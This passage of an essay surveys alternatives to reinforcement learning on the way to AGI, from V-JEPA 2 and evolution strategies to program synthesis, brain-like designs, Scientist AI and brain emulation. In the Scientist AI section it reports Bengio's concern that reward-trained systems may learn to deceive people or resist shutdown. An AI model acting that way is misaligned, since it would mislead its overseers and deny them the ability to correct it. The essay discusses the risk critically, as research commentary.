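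V-JEPA 2 avoids RL in the narrow sense, because it uses the distance to the goal to choose a movement but never to adjust a policy or value function. It only loosely counts as RL in the broad sense, since it learned from the consequences of actions that people had chosen. LeCun's full design, set out in 2022, is closer to RL. It includes a trainable "critic" that estimates future cost, which is a value function with the sign reversed, and he would use RL to make corrections when a plan goes wrong.

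LeCun also argues that such systems are easy to control. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that, once given goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals." His argument depends on the world model being accurate and the goal covering everything that matters. A robot told to make a scene match a picture could succeed and still knock over a glass outside the frame.

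LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round to develop the approach, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that it did so without a product or a research result of its own. In September 2026 it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero have since claimed that a small model can represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size. A better representation would help a planner, but it doesn't by itself mean the system can do more work.

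General world models are also short of data. First-person video of everyday tasks is much scarcer than text, so companies now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. The head of one start-up told the publication Transformer that today's models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2.

### Evolution strategies

Training normally uses backpropagation, a calculation that traces an error back through the network to find how each parameter contributed to it. Evolution strategies do without it. A program makes N copies of the network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original towards the copies that did well:

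θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ_n z_n · ε_n

θ stands for the parameters, ε_n is the noise added to copy n, and α sets the size of the step. z_n is the copy's score relative to the group's, in the same way as the advantage in GRPO. In this invented example, only the first of two parameters affects the score.

| Copy | Noise on first parameter | Noise on second parameter | Correct answers | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
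| 1 | +1 | +1 | 60% | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 60% | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 20% | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 20% | −1 |

The average of z times the noise is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 for the first parameter and (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0 for the second. The update therefore increases the first parameter, which is the one that matters, and leaves the second unchanged, although nobody specified in the program which one matters.

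Most researchers assumed that evolution strategies were hopeless for a network with billions of parameters. Earlier projects had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with a few million. Qiu, Gan and colleagues succeeded with only 30 copies in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950, as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat two RL algorithms on all seven language models tested, raising average accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, one of the two. In another test, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model, while those trained with evolution strategies never did.

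In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reused the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO. This time GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Two of the language models were also in the earlier study, so their Countdown scores can be compared across the two studies.

| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
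|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

GRPO's scores rose by 42 and 23 points from the first study to the second, so much of the advantage in the first study probably came from RL runs that performed well below what RL can achieve.

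Abdi and colleagues also found that a model trained with evolution strategies gradually lost its earlier ability to finish everyday descriptions sensibly, while a model trained with GRPO did not. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to the small training set and reports that suitable settings largely prevent it. In its experiments, GRPO improved first attempts more, but models trained with evolution strategies solved more problems when given 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier setting, the model trained with GRPO did worse than its base model at both 16 and 32 attempts. Evolution strategies may therefore avoid some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in RL.

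The method can also pretrain models, not just fine-tune them. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computation needed to generate the noise and pretrained a small language model from scratch, using up to a million copies. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by a basic form of backpropagation. The result is impressive, but good language models need about 1 bit per byte or less.

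Fine-tuning by evolution strategies counts as RL in the narrow sense used here, because it adjusts a policy from reward, even though it does not assign credit to individual actions. Qiu and colleagues present it as going beyond RL, but Ba and colleagues give it the same objective as GRPO, the expected reward of the model's answers. Pretraining by evolution strategies does not count as RL, because its score measures prediction accuracy.

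### Neurosymbolic methods and program synthesis

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A program that needs millions of games to learn to play chess well may be very skilled, but by this definition it isn't very intelligent. He argues that deep learning is good at recognising patterns but poor at finding an exact rule from a few examples, and that a short computer program is the natural way to express such a rule. Program synthesis searches for a program that reproduces the examples, then runs it on a new case.

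The search grows rapidly with program length. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million five-step programs and about ten trillion ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain. Ndea, a company Chollet co-founded in 2025, is working on this combination of neural networks and program search. It is a kind of neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules or programs.

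Some combinations already work well on particular tasks. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than the model managed unaided. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from the same year, a language model suggests extra lines and points, and another program makes logical deductions. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems after learning from about 100 million computer-generated examples. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

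All these systems rely on a program to check or score results, so they share RLVR's difficulty with work that no program can grade. The evidence that they can do something language models can't is also weakening, because reasoning models have improved so much at ARC-AGI. Chollet answers that reasoning models themselves perform a kind of guided program search. Unreasonable Labs, which Cao co-founded, says its neurosymbolic system proposed a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But when a writer for Transformer and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it suggested something similar.

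Program synthesis doesn't need RL in the narrow sense. AlphaGeometry was trained without reward, and AlphaEvolve improves programs without changing the language models that write them. But AlphaEvolve does learn by trial and error, so it counts as RL in the broad sense.

### Brain-like designs

A design that copies the human brain's learning algorithm would not be a language model, but in Byrnes's version it would contain RL. In his other writing on brain-like AGI, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, which builds a world model by prediction. The steering part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose inborn reactions to things like pain, food and company supply the reward.

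Suppose someone thinks of walking to the bakery in the rain. The world model predicts wet clothes and fresh bread, and a learned value function estimates how good that outcome would be. If the estimate is high enough, the thought persists and leads to action; otherwise, another thought replaces it. The reward from tasting the bread then corrects the estimate. Byrnes's AGI would need RL to choose its thoughts as well as its movements, because prediction alone would not make it prefer one future to another or keep working on a hard question for a month.

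People are the best evidence for this route. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes notes that there are eight billion copies of basically one brain design, and that a copy can learn industrial design, or learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning it. The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the algorithm. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, also says in *Transformer* that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general, because they have inborn biases for things like faces and social decisions. If so, copying the cortex without those biases would give a much weaker system.

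### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that explains the world but has no goals of its own. He worries that a system trained to maximize reward may learn to deceive people or resist being switched off, because both can protect its reward. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how probable different answers to a question are.

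Each theory gets a probability from Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) · P(theory)

The system would also try to explain why people write what they do. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that a food supplement works, and then reads a seller's claim that it does. If sellers would make that claim 95% of the time when the supplement worked and 90% of the time when it didn't, the probability rises only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.72), or about 21%. A language model trained only to predict such pages would learn to repeat the claim.

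Because there are too many theories to list, Bengio proposes training a network to generate them in proportion to their probability. If one theory has a probability of 70% and its rival 30%, a reward maximizer would always generate the first, while this network would generate the second 30% of the time. But the network still learns from a score, and researchers have shown that a leading method for training such networks is equivalent to RL with a bonus for variety. So this route may still use the mathematics of RL, even though it doesn't reward the network for what happens in the world.

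So far the evidence consists of theory and small tests on problems such as proposing molecules. Nobody has built a Scientist AI with broad knowledge. A system that never acts couldn't run a research project by itself. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out the answers, but the combination would be an agent, which Bengio wants to avoid. He suggests using the system to help human scientists and to block dangerous actions by other AIs.

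### Brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy the solution that evolution produced, much as someone can copy a computer file in a language they can't read. Scientists would scan a brain, trace every neuron and connection, work out how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and simulate the result. They would need to understand how the parts work but not how they produce thought.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, or how chemicals alter the brain's behaviour. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simplified simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar.

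The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which took 1.6 petabytes. At that rate, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about two million petabytes. Better scanning could greatly reduce that figure, but this route still looks the least likely to work soon.

The builders of a brain emulation wouldn't need to train anything by RL. But the emulation would include the brain's dopamine cells, whose activity matches the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, so an accurate emulation would learn by RL in the narrow sense even if nobody programmed it to.

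### Does "RL is the only route" survive?

If reinforcement learning is defined broadly, the claim that it is the only plausible route to AGI is nearly true. But the claim barely helps an engineer choose a method, because AlphaEvolve, an emulated brain and LeCun's complete design would all count as reinforcement learning.

In the narrow sense, the claim is unproven. V-JEPA 2 and AlphaGeometry show that planning and difficult reasoning can work without reward-driven changes to a policy. Neither is close to general, and tasks like V-JEPA 2's picking up cups cover very little of the intellectual work that people do. No system trained mainly by RL has shown general ability either. Language models, the broadest systems available, get most of their knowledge from prediction.

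Hybrids make the question harder to settle, because if one led to AGI, people could argue indefinitely about whether RL was the route or one component. DreamerV3, a DeepMind program, learns a world model and then uses RL to train a policy on the futures that model predicts. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside V-JEPA 2's world model to speed up its planning, and that training might use RL. Ba and colleagues found that running GRPO and evolution strategies one after the other combined some of the strengths of both.

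Showing that every known alternative fails wouldn't establish RL as the only route either, because a method nobody has thought of could still work. A 2014 list of image generation methods, for example, could not have included the diffusion method published in 2015. Suppose someone gives RL a 50% chance of being the route to AGI, the known alternatives 40%, and an unknown method 10%. If all the known alternatives then fail, RL's probability rises to 50/60, or 83%, but the unknown method's also rises, to 17%.

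| Route | Best evidence | Main weakness | RL in the narrow sense? | RL in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling prediction | The broad knowledge of language models | No leading system relies on it alone | No | No |
| World models with planning | Robot arms that handle objects in unfamiliar laboratories | Short plans, with intermediate goals supplied by people | No in V-JEPA 2; partly in LeCun's full design | Yes |
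| Evolution strategies | Results close to GRPO's on reasoning tasks | Tested on small models; may erode older skills | Yes when the score is a reward, though without credit for single actions | Yes when the score is a reward |
| Neurosymbolic methods and program synthesis | Olympiad geometry and new algorithms | Needs results that a program can check | No | Often |
| Brain-like designs | Human beings | Nobody knows the algorithm | Yes | Yes |
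| Scientist AI | Theory and small experiments | Nobody has built one with broad knowledge | Debatable, because the training resembles RL | No, unless someone uses it as an agent |
| Brain emulation | A partial simulation of a fruit fly's brain | The human brain is vastly larger, and wiring isn't enough | Not to build it, but the copy would use it | Yes |
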